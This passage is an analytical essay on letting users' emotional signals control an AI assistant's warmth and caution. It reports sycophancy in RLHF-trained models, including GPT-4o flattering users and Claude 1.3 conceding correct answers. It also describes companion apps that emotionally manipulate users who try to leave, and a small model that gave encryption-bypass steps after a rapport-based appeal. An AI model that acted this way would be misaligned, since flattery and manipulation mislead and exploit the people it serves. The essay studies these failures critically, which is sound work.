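# Should an AI's Relational State Be Controlled by the User's Emotional Signals?

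## What is an AI's relational state, and how could a user's emotions control it?

An AI assistant's relational state is the part of its condition that determines how it treats a particular user, including how warm and cautious it is and how much it volunteers. Two people can ask the same assistant the same question, and one gets a brisk answer while the other gets an apologetic one full of double-checking because something went wrong earlier in that conversation. Many chat assistants have no separate component for this. They consist of a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, and an application that controls what text the model receives. Developers can add such a component, and some researchers have built one.

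One option is to let the user's emotional signals control the AI's relational state. An emotional signal is anything the user says or does that the system takes as evidence of how they feel, whether they state the feeling or the system infers it. Under this design, an assistant that has upset someone stays guarded or contrite until that person shows approval, even if it judges that the matter is closed. Whether this design is wise depends heavily on how developers build it.

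### Where the state lives

The simplest relational state is a variable that the application stores outside the language model. *Relationship Management System* (Sedoshkin, 2025) describes a design that keeps a record for each user, with a relationship stage, scores for trust, engagement and self-disclosure, and counts of avoided topics and conflicts. Software recomputes the scores after every session, and fixed rules determine when the stage changes. For example, a user moves from stage one to stage two after at least three sessions if their trust score is at least 3 out of 10.

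Such a variable is not a feeling and need not track one. Its update rule shows what it tracks, while its name tells you very little. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) calls the trust score in a similar design "a stored scalar with an update rule, not psychological trust". The score rises with the length of the user's message and with any mention of shared history, by at most 0.04 a turn on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never falls. A furious message therefore raises "trust" as much as a grateful one of the same length.

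A stored number has no effect until it reaches the model, often as an instruction in the prompt. The prompt is the text that an application places before the conversation. Sedoshkin's design builds this text from the current stage, a goal for the coming week or so, the day's tactics and some remembered facts about the user. A cruder version might read: "You recently gave this user wrong information. Apologise briefly, check every date, offer no suggestions."

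The state can also take the form of a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) found a single neuron in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that shifts a fictional texting partner between warm and distant. Three other language models rated the replies blind for distance, from 1 to 5. Their averages were between 2.6 and 3.0 with the neuron turned up, about 1.1 with no change, and no higher than 2.0 when the researchers turned up a random neuron instead. The effect wasn't limited to tone. When asked for 9 times 6, the distant character sometimes replied "Who cares about math", and it gave the answer in only one of three trials. That is a tiny sample, but a bad sign for anyone who wants a change of stance to go with more careful work.

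Chawla and Dhiman also set the schedule of warm and cool turns from outside, so the neuron did not maintain a lasting state itself. Larger models may not maintain one either. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's behaviour, including how sycophantic it is. The patterns follow the current passage. The researchers found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in neural activity, although the model can recover an earlier mood by drawing on earlier text. They do not claim that the model feels anything. A lasting relational state will therefore probably need to be stored in a transcript or database, whatever then carries it into the model's behaviour.

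### The approval gate

An approval gate is a rule under which the relational state opens only when the system registers the user's approval. It works as a small state machine, meaning a device with a few possible conditions and a fixed list of the events that move it between them. Take three conditions:

- Guarded: polite and brief, slow to speculate or to share.
- Repair: apologetic and cautious, with no unprompted suggestions.
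- Open: warm and forthcoming, free to volunteer ideas.

On each turn, the user sends a signal. A detector, which could be another language model or a few lines of code attached to a button, converts the signal into a reading such as "approves", "disapproves" or "unclear". The rule then combines this reading with the current state to set the next state.

| Current state | What the system registers | Next state | Can the assistant make the move by itself? |
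|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Hostility or distrust from the user | Guarded | Yes |
| Open or guarded | A mistake, whoever notices it | Repair | Yes |
| Guarded | The user's approval | Open | No |
| Repair | The user's acceptance of the correction | Open | No |
| Guarded or repair | Silence, or an unclear reply | No change | Does not arise |

The assistant can tighten its own state, but only the user's reaction can loosen it. The assistant may not declare a mistake settled on the grounds that it has checked the facts or that enough time has passed. But it writes the messages that the user reacts to, so it has a good deal of influence over the reaction, whether by fixing the problem or by grovelling. Much of the dispute about approval gates is about that influence.

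Suppose a self-employed designer asks an assistant when her tax return is due, and it tells her 30 April. She then finds on the tax authority's website that the deadline is 15 April, and she comes back annoyed. The assistant enters a "repair" state. It apologises, gives the right date, rechecks the other dates it has given her and stops offering tips about deductions. It returns to its "open" state only when it detects that she has accepted the correction.

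In its engineering sense, repair means that an assistant corrects a mistake, explains it and prevents it from happening again. The gate measures only whether the user accepts the repair, which can differ from whether the repair is correct. If the assistant had replaced 30 April with a second wrong date and the designer had believed it, the gate would have opened. If it gave the right date and she stayed angry about a late fee, the gate would stay shut, and she might miss a useful warning about her next payment because unprompted suggestions are off. Sedoshkin's design has the same gap. It counts a "recovery" as successful when the user's trust score rises by half a point, or engagement by two points, within three to seven days, whether or not anyone has corrected the mistake.

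### Explicit approval and inferred emotion

The designer could let the user close the matter through explicit approval, a deliberate act of acceptance such as pressing a button marked "settled" or writing that it is sorted. Or the system could rely on inferred emotion, a feeling that software attributes to her from her words, voice, face or behaviour. For example, she might be answering quickly again and have stopped using capital letters.

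These signals convey different information. She can press the button while still furious, since accepting a correction does not mean forgiving the error. She can also sound cheerful because she has not noticed that the new date is wrong too.

Explicit approval is the cleaner of the two signals, but users rarely give it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that asking for it often can make people less satisfied. If users pressed a "settled" button about as rarely, an assistant that stayed contrite until they did would stay contrite with nearly all of them permanently. This makes inferring approval more attractive.

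Inferring a user's emotions has its own problems. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve a model using feedback that users had given in passing in real chat logs. The content of that feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. This evidence is indirect because they studied model performance, not emotion detection, but it suggests that what people reveal in passing is a noisy guide even to what they want from an answer.

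### How approval enters training

So far, approval has only changed a label. A related kind of approval is also used to train the models, and the main worry about the gate starts with that training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. After its initial training, a language model continues text and often rambles when someone asks it a question. Developers first train it to follow instructions, typically on examples of good answers. People then compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out these steps and describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers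 a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies usually keep updating the preference data and the models that learn from it, so people's reactions to a current assistant can shape later versions.

People cannot grade every answer that training requires, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer to a question. They fit it to human comparisons, so that the answer people preferred tends to score higher than the one they rejected. The score therefore predicts approval, and truth affects it only as far as raters recognise and reward it. A rater who does not know the tax deadline has no reason to mark down an answer that wrongly gives it as 30 April. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn that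 preference, and training the assistant to score well on it can then make the assistant more agreeable than before.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira and colleagues restrict the word to affirming a user's stance against the facts or sound judgement, whereas Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, apply it to any seeking of human approval in unwanted ways. The broader habit is better called approval-seeking, which means choosing behaviour because it produces signs of approval, whether or not the behaviour deserves them. A fourth apology can be approval-seeking even if everything in it is true. In one test, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake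 on 98% of questions. That is an old model, but the failure matters for the gate because an assistant with this habit would enter repair over a deadline it had got right.

### Three places where the signal can act

The designer now writes, "OK, thanks, that's sorted." Her message can do its work in three places.

In the most limited arrangement, the user's emotional signal only switches the state. Software outside the model reads the message, changes the state from "repair" to "open" and discards the signal, and the model receives a different instruction on the next turn. This doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so any tendency to seek approval must have come from earlier training. But the prompt can still reveal what would end the repair state, for example by telling the model to stay apologetic "until the user accepts the correction". An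 instruction that only describes how to behave now avoids this.

More often the signal, here the designer's anger, also stays in the conversation, where the model can respond to it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* that models given emotional context frequently sidestep evaluation, rephrase what the user said or redirect the conversation. If the designer, still upset, asks whether she can deduct a holiday flight, the model may offer sympathy when she needs to be told no. This involves no training, and the effect need not outlast the conversation unless the application's memory carries it forward.

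The user's emotional signals can also become a training reward. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the user and, after every reply, updates one number for how upset the user is and another for how willing they are to trust and engage. (*EIBench* calls the second number "relational state", but it describes the simulated user's attitude, not the assistant's stance.) The model being trained is rewarded when these numbers improve. In one of the four types of scene, which is very close to the tax case, the model has made a mistake and has to rebuild trust. This kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the benchmark from −22.4 to +22.4, where zero means the user ended up as they started. *RLVER* (2025) also uses a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. *EIBench* guards against plain appeasement by including scenes in which the model must keep a boundary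 under pressure. In a repair scene, though, the model could earn the reward for calming the simulated user either by fixing the error or by sounding as if it had.

OpenAI has also used real users' approval as a reward. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause this and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. A thumbs-up is explicit approval, so asking people directly does not remove the problem.

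The case for a gate could therefore be stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others. When approval only flips a switch, a misreading causes one user an awkward conversation, and a reset undoes it. When the emotion stays in the transcript, the damage depends on how the model already behaves around upset people. When approval becomes a reward, each undeserved instance slightly changes the weights for every user, and the designer cannot reverse that by ending the conversation. A person could reasonably accept the gate as a switch and reject it as a reward. Keeping the two separate takes discipline, however, because a log of which replies opened the gate is ready-made training data.

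### Two rival claims

The case for letting a user's emotions control an AI's relational state starts from a common annoyance. The forum essay *Can You Care Without Feeling* describes correcting a model, again, for misreading a table and getting the same "polite but emotionally hollow apology". Another, *Relational Alignment*, calls for assistants that remember what a user has flagged and have protocols for repair. Its aims include "Accountability, even in asymmetry". *Artificial Remorse* comes closer to a mechanism by proposing a persistent internal signal. The signal grows when the system could have acted better, and human feedback adjusts it. The essay admits that a system might learn to fake the regret.

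*Relational Alignment* does not settle who decides when a repair is finished. The approval gate gives that decision to the user, and its defenders claim that this makes the assistant accountable to the person it affects. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

Critics claim that the gate teaches the assistant to win approval. *Position* (2026) argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement, and that sycophancy is a predictable result. The same reasoning applies if the gate's openings feed back into training, because the system would reinforce whatever ended the designer's displeasure, whether that was giving her the right date or something else.

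Both claims could be true of the same system, which would then be accountable to its user and also flatter her. Both could also be false. A gate that works only as a switch may teach the assistant nothing, and if the designer can only withhold her approval, the gate may not give her much say either.

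## Which systems already change how they treat users according to the users' feelings?

Companion apps, research prototypes and ChatGPT have all changed how they treat people in response to signs of how those people feel. They respond to different signals, and in very different ways. Some become more careful with a person who seems upset, while others become clingier with a person who wants to leave.

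### Companions with relationship levels

The clearest commercial example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It offers several animated companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character for adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review by an American non-profit, found that users raise their relationship level by spending time talking to a Grok companion and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a "streak" of use unlocks clothing for the character.

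Time and compliance are weak evidence of what a user feels. Someone who talks to Ani for four hours may be delighted, lonely, or unable to sleep, and the level goes up in every case. An approval gate also requires the assistant to satisfy the user before the relationship opens, whereas Ani's users have to satisfy a character whose tastes the company chose.

The testers ran accounts for users aged 13 to 17 between November 2025 and January 2026, some with true birth dates and some with false ones. They saw companions act possessively, compare themselves with the user's real friends and speak with unearned authority about the user's decisions. The app sent notifications inviting users back. When a tester asked one companion to talk "all night", it agreed at once. Common Sense Media concludes that these features create dependency. The testers did not follow ordinary users over months, so their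 report is good evidence of how the companions behave but weaker evidence of how often people come to depend on them.

The review found that Good Rudi, the companion meant for teenagers, began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content after prolonged conversations. The review does not trace this to the relationship level, but the finding should still worry anyone designing a relational state that loosens over time, because limits that held at the start of a conversation had gone by the end.

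At least one Grok character was instructed to keep users engaged. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* printed a prompt for a conspiracy-theorist persona, which included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a sign that the user has had enough for now. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps and classified them.

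In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or had the character grab the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies out of 200, so a companion app can evidently operate without these tactics.

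It is unclear from the audit whether developers scripted these replies or the models learned them in training. Four exchanges were enough to produce them, so a long history isn't necessary.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or a manipulative message taken from the audit. After the plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said she had "one more thing" to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When she pleaded with them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. The "one more thing" message worked mainly by making people curious. Anger led to some of the extra messages across all the tactics, and enjoyment explained none of the effect.

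The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many people were just being polite. A system that treats longer conversations as a sign of a warmer relationship would count these exchanges as successes.

The tactics that work best may not drive users away. In another experiment, 1,137 people looked at one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Ratings were much higher after the needy plea and the arm-grabbing than after the neutral farewell, but about the same after the teaser. These are intentions about an imaginary product, so they are only a rough guide to what customers do. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. Noticing it seems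 to help. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that curiosity has less hold on people once they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

### When the quarrel is the product

In design, a dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards the company's interests at the expense of their own. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) classifies those found in chatbots, which range from extracting data to creating a sense of intimacy that prolongs use. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on those that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

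One of the seven patterns, called baiting, comes close to an approval gate. Users reported that their chatbot accused them of not "really" loving it, or of secretly being interested in someone else. They wanted to defend themselves and make up, but then ran into a paywall. One user explained that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly".

An approval gate would rely on the same wish to make up. If an assistant stays hurt or contrite until the user relents, the user has to work to repair the relationship, and a company that charges by the message earns more the longer that takes. A company that sells a tax assistant by flat subscription has little to gain from a long reconciliation. Whether the same rule is considerate or predatory could therefore depend on the business using it.

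Hiniker and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a reset button would solve the problem. One user's companion kept begging her not to abandon it. She sometimes pressed "regenerate" to replace the message, but then felt bad for having "erased or ignored" what it said.

These examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai. They show that the patterns occur, but not how often.

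### A prototype that looks for signs of decline

Sedoshkin's Relationship Management System, whose stored scores and stage rules were described earlier, is designed to detect when a relationship is going wrong and repair it. A "trust evaluator" calculates the scores from signals such as the user's wording, reply times and frequency of visits. A "regression risk score" then estimates whether the relationship is deteriorating. If the risk is high enough, the system starts a "recovery arc", a plan for the next few days of conversation.

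The risk score is a weighted sum:

R = 3.0T + 2.5E + 2.0F + 1.5A + 1.0C

T, E and F stand for recent falls in trust, engagement and visit frequency, A for avoided topics, and C for conflicts. Each runs from 0 to 1, so R runs from 0 to 10. A score below 2 counts as healthy, and a score of 6 activates recovery.

The score gives more weight to disengagement than to conflict. If a user argues with the assistant in every session but keeps visiting, and her trust and engagement scores stay steady, the conflict adds at most 1 point and the relationship counts as healthy. When a user quietly loses interest, lower engagement and fewer visits can add 4.5 points on their own. No term represents whether the assistant made a mistake, so the score mostly predicts who is about to stop using the product.

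The recovery arcs are gentler than this might suggest. In one, the system acknowledges the distance and asks what would help. In another, it lets the user choose the topics. When a user has nearly left, it sends a single thoughtful message and then leaves them alone, which is much better than what most of the audited companion apps do when users say goodbye. After a serious incident, it apologises immediately, pauses and then makes a concrete change. Users can erase the system's memory or opt out of recovery messages, and safety filters take priority over any arc.

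Sedoshkin tested the system on synthetic conversations and in a four-week pilot with real users. The reported rate of relationships in decline was 8.4% with the full system, 10.3% without recovery arcs and 13.5% with an ordinary chatbot. It's hard to put much weight on these figures because the paper never gives the number of users in each group, and its text and tables disagree. The average error in the trust score is 0.46 in the text and 0.80 in a table, and the correlation between the engagement score and human ratings is 0.78 in one place and 0.34 in the other.

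The recovery results are odd too. All four arcs, from the single message to the emergency apology, succeed about 60% of the time and take 3.5 sessions. These figures should differ between arcs if the kind of repair matters at all. The main problems in the review of failures, missed sarcasm and "over-apology loops", are more believable. Such loops are to be expected when a system judges a repair by the user's mood.

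### A prototype that asks for consent

LEKIA 2.0, a prototype for emotional support, checks whether the user is willing to continue rather than whether they seem to be in a good mood. In *From Stateless to Situated*, Zhao, Clover and Li (2026) modelled it on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of talking therapy. Its conversations move through four stages: assessment, education, intervention and homework. One part of the software records the user's situation, and another controls which stage the conversation is in.

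The conversation must pass two gates to move to the next stage. The "rule gate" checks whether the goals of the current stage have been met. In the education stage, for example, the assistant should have pointed out a recurring pattern in the user's thinking and given some concrete advice. Only then can it offer to continue. The "user gate" evaluates the user's reply to that offer. If the user refuses, hesitates or changes the subject, the stage stays the same and the assistant must wait three turns before asking again.

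The user's agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which improves on a plain approval gate. In the earlier example of the designer and her tax deadline, a rule gate could require the assistant to check the new date against the tax authority's website before asking her whether the matter was settled. The assistant could not then treat her cheerful "thanks" as closing a repair it had never made. The gate would not help, however, if she stayed angry after a good correction.

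To test the design, Zhao and colleagues compared LEKIA with two simpler systems that used the same language model, one with a single general prompt and one with a different prompt for each stage, with the gates and the waiting period written as instructions. Another language model simulated the people seeking help, and the comparison used a filtered set of 300 conversations. An AI judge scored whether each system had completed the work of each stage.

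| Stage completed | Single prompt | Rules in the prompt | LEKIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Education | 44% | 70% | 92% |
| Intervention | 71% | 51% | 81% |
| Homework | 21% | 36% | 85% |

The 21% figure is doubtful because a breakdown by problem type puts the same system between 32% and 61% in every category listed. LEKIA leads on homework with either set of figures.

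A harder test used 50 simulated people who strongly resisted help. LEKIA backed off immediately in 84% of cases, compared with 30% for the single prompt and 42% for the written rules. LEKIA never asked again during the waiting period, while the system with written rules asked again in 48% of cases and the system without any such rules in 28%. LEKIA's result is expected, because ordinary code counts its turns. It is still a good argument for putting such rules in code, because a language model can fail to follow a written instruction to wait.

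LEKIA failed to back off immediately in 16% of the resistant cases. This doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' stronger claim that the system's structure guarantees consent by making it impossible to advance against a person's will. A likely reason for the failures is that code can enforce a refusal only after a language model has recognised it, and how well models do this is a separate problem. Nobody has yet tested LEKIA with real people in distress, who may refuse less clearly than a simulated person scripted to resist.

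### Proposals that do not let mood decide

Some independent proposals are designed to keep a relational state but make it depend less on the user's mood. Little or no evidence supports them, but they illustrate choices a designer could make.

YuHun, a prototype described on an online forum, is meant to apologise when it recognises that it has misread the user, not merely because the user is displeased. This would stop it from apologising for a correct answer because someone got angry about it. But Sharma and colleagues' experiments, covered earlier, showed an assistant admitting to mistakes it had not made as soon as someone objected. Unless YuHun has some independent way of checking whether it misread the user, the user's displeasure could lead it to believe that it did and to apologise.

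Verified Relational Alignment is a long prompt by the forum user CMDiamond. It tells the model that trust comes from mutual challenge and that good rapport never relaxes the model's limits. To test it, one person held a ten-turn conversation with each of two small models, once with this prompt and once with a standard one. On the sixth turn, the tester appealed to their rapport and asked for steps to bypass encryption. Llama 3.1 8B gave the steps under the standard prompt but refused under the new one. The other model refused under both.

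That result comes from comparing just one conversation with each prompt. The new prompt also explicitly banned helping with illegal acts, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with trust, and a commenter made a similar point. The forum's moderators later delisted the post for breaking their rules on AI-written text. Still, the idea that a closer relationship should bring more frankness but no exceptions is a sensible one for design.

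Creed Space's *Bilateral alignment* turns a similar idea into four levels of trust, called newcomer, trusted, partner and bonded. A "newcomer" assistant may read and search, and the user confirms every action. A "bonded" assistant may use all its tools, limited only by a "safety floor" that is the same at every level and that no user preference can lower. The assistant may also disagree more freely as trust grows. A "trusted" assistant challenges the user directly, so a warmer relationship should bring more criticism, whereas an approval-seeking system might criticize less.

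A designer might object to relying on the floor alone for safety, because many damaging mistakes are neither malicious nor forbidden. An assistant that files the wrong tax return breaks no rule about deception or coercion. At the "partner" level the user still confirms critical actions, but at the "bonded" level only the floor remains, so a strong relationship removes a check unrelated to how well the user and the assistant get along. The framework is only a design so far, and Creed Space acknowledges that no component enforces these permissions.

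### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used emotional signals to decide which model should answer. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they reply, and OpenAI says they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

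*OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reports that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions and that OpenAI was facing a wrongful death lawsuit after a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for months died by suicide.

By the end of September, a broader range of conversations could trigger a switch to another model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system being tested might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided whether to switch for each message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went well beyond acute distress and that users would notice the switch only if they asked.

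Reactions were mixed, as Bellan notes. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, written by a user, complained that OpenAI was silently intercepting prompts. It compared this with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's recent statement about treating adult users like adults. The complaint has some force even for people who want the safeguard. Someone writing about a bereavement may be sad without being in danger, and the system replaces the model she chose without telling her. If she dislikes the replacement, she has a reason to hide her feelings next time.

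Even so, routing avoids the main danger of an approval gate. The user's distress changes which model answers, but neither model has to win her approval for the arrangement to end. The system chooses a model again at her next message, so she does not have to cheer up, forgive anyone or press a button.

It is harder to say whether routing improved replies. On 3 October OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. That figure is for the new default model, so it isn't evidence that routing helped. If anything, it suggests that improving the default model could make a hidden switch less necessary.

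### How the designs compare

None of the systems below treats a user's explicit approval as enough to settle a mistake. The full approval gate is still mostly an idea, so evidence for and against it has to come from systems that share some of its parts.

| System | Signal it reads | State it changes | What it unlocks | Who can override it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok companions, including Ani | Time spent, streaks, doing what the character "likes" | Relationship level | Higher levels; clothing through streaks | xAI sets the rules | Product tests by Common Sense Media |
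| Companion apps at a goodbye | The user's wish to leave | Tone, which may turn needy, teasing or coercive | Nothing for the user | The user can still leave | Audit of 1,200 replies and experiments with over 3,000 adults by De Freitas and colleagues |
| Relationship Management System | Estimated trust, engagement, disclosure and visits | Relationship stage and recovery plan | More personal conversation | The user can erase memory or refuse outreach; safety filters take priority | Simulations and a pilot of unstated size by Sedoshkin |
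| LEKIA 2.0 | Willingness to continue | Stage of support | The next stage, once the current work is complete | The user can refuse to advance | Simulated users only, by Zhao and colleagues |
| YuHun | A misreading that the assistant recognises | Whether it apologises | A reasoned apology | Not specified | An illustrative example |
| Verified Relational Alignment | Mutual challenge | Frankness and collaboration | More direct disagreement | Fixed limits take priority over trust | One conversation per condition on two small models, by CMDiamond |
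| Bilateral Alignment | The relationship's track record | Level of trust | More initiative and access to tools | The safety floor takes priority over the user | Design only, by Creed Space |
| ChatGPT safety routing, as of September 2025 | Distress, later emotional topics more broadly | Which model answers | A more cautious reply | OpenAI; the user's choice of model does not prevent it | Company statements and users' reports |

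## Does needing the user's approval make an assistant accountable?

The best argument for an approval gate is that it lets the person who would have borne the cost of a mistake decide when it has been resolved. In the tax example, that person is the designer, who relied on the assistant's date and would have paid the penalty for filing late. If the assistant could leave the "repair" state whenever it judged that it had apologised enough, it would be judging its own case and would answer to nobody.

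Advocates of relational alignment offer a practical reason for requiring the user's approval. In their typical example, a user corrects an assistant's summary of her CV and stresses that the correction matters to her. The assistant apologises, then makes the same mistake a week later. An assistant that considered the matter closed once it had apologised would have been wrong, and only the user was in a position to notice. Memory also carries a risk, since one misunderstanding could influence every later conversation. Somebody needs the power to end that influence, and the approval requirement gives the user that power as well.

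### Who may forgive a mistake?

Philosophers use the word "standing" for a person's entitlement to forgive a particular wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, the usual assumption is that not just anyone has it. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, for example, holds that he could forgive someone for embezzling his money, but that it would be ludicrous for him to forgive Hitler for what he did to the Jews. If Alfred's lie to Betty makes her late to collect her brother Todd, then Todd, as an indirect victim, plausibly has standing as well as Betty.

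On this view, neither the assistant nor the company that runs it can settle the matter for the designer. A company timer that reopens the assistant after a day, for instance, would not settle it. Requiring approval only from her account may still be too narrow. If she had passed the wrong date on to a friend who then filed late, the friend would also have standing in the matter but would have no button to press.

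In *Taking it Personally*, Chaplin challenges the usual view that only victims can forgive, and *The Standing to Forgive* allows third parties to forgive in some circumstances. But an assistant that forgives itself is not a third party, because it made the mistake.

The argument from standing is weaker on what the gate measures, because a quarrel can end without forgiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes several ways this can happen. If 30 April had been the right date, the assistant would have done nothing wrong and there would be nothing to forgive. If the designer had told the assistant that she lived in another country, it would have an excuse. She might also condone the mistake by shrugging it off, or still blame the assistant but go back to normal because she needs an invoice in ten minutes. An approval gate would keep a blameless assistant apologising for as long as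 she stayed annoyed, and it would open when she shrugged off the mistake or needed the invoice, even though she hadn't forgiven the assistant.

Inferred emotion fits the argument from standing especially badly. Many philosophers think forgiving someone means overcoming resentment, but they usually add that this has to happen for a reason and through some effort. Resentment that disappears after a blow to the head or fades over the years doesn't count. So if the designer comes back from lunch in a better mood and the gate opens, she has not forgiven anything. Other philosophers treat saying "I forgive you" as a deliberate act that expresses an attitude or commits the speaker to behaving differently. Explicit approval is much closer to that. The argument therefore supports giving her an approval button, but gives almost no support to reading her mood.

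It is also doubtful that anyone can forgive an assistant, since many philosophers hold that forgiveness requires a blameworthy wrongdoer, and an assistant may not be one. Defenders of the gate would do better to drop the word "forgiveness" and claim only that the user should have the authority to close the matter. A customer can refuse to sign off on a plumber's repair without having any view of the plumber's moral character.

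Even this narrower claim has a problem, because authority to accept a repair includes the freedom to refuse it, and the designer is under pressure to accept. While she withholds approval, the assistant is cautious and volunteers nothing. To get the useful assistant back, she has to approve the repair even if she isn't satisfied with it.

### Which parts of accountability does the gate supply?

Accepting a repair is the last step in a process, and accountability also covers the earlier steps. The definition of accountability used earlier comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which discusses officials in the European Union. Bovens calls the two parties the actor, who has to answer, and the forum, the person or body that receives the answer. The actor doesn't have to face consequences in every case, but they have to be possible. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor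 is only providing information.

| Part of accountability | Does a simple approval gate supply it? | In the tax case |
|---|---|---|
| A forum | Yes, the user | The designer |
| An explanation and justification | No | "Sorry, it's 15 April" can open the gate without a word about where 30 April came from |
| Questions | Only if the user asks them | She can approve before she gets an answer |
| Judgement | Yes, whether or not it is informed | She may accept a new date without checking it |
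| Possible consequences | Yes, continued restriction | The assistant offers no tips until she accepts |

The missing explanation matters because she can't learn the cause of the error from an apology. The assistant might have used last year's deadline, used another country's, or guessed. These faults need different fixes, and only some of them cast doubt on the other dates it has given her. A rule requiring the assistant to explain its errors would help, but a language model can write a plausible explanation even when it is false. She would also need something she could check, such as the page the assistant consulted.

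Her judgement is also a weak point, since people often consult a tax assistant precisely because they do not know the rules. The forums in Bovens's examples, by contrast, include courts, parliaments and audit offices, which can investigate for themselves. The designer was lucky that a deadline is easy to look up. If the assistant had wrongly told her that she could deduct her rent, she might never have found out, and the approval gate would have stayed open, because it does nothing about a mistake until somebody notices it.

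The gate has a real consequence, but it falls mainly on the designer. Bovens mentions fines, resignations, bad publicity and vetoes as consequences, and the gate is most like a veto, since the designer can block the assistant's return to normal. A minister who resigns loses a job, but there is no good reason to think an assistant loses anything by staying in repair. The designer loses the assistant's suggestions, and the company loses something only if she stops paying.

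Bovens also allows the consequences to come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. The designer's disapproval could work similarly if it reached someone with power over the company. If a gate discards her signal after changing the state, the signal can't be used to train a model to please her, but the company also can't use it to learn that the assistant is getting tax deadlines wrong.

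A gate that follows the user's mood from turn to turn is probably better described as responsive than accountable. Bovens distinguishes the two. Being responsive means taking account of what people need and prefer, which can be valuable, but it does not involve justifying past conduct to anyone. For example, a waiter who brings free bread to a customer who looks unhappy has responded to her without explaining why her soup was cold.

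### Do people behave better when they have to answer to others?

Even if a designer added the missing parts, it would still be unclear whether answering to the user led to better work. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on accountability in people and asked when it reduces bias in their judgements, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse.

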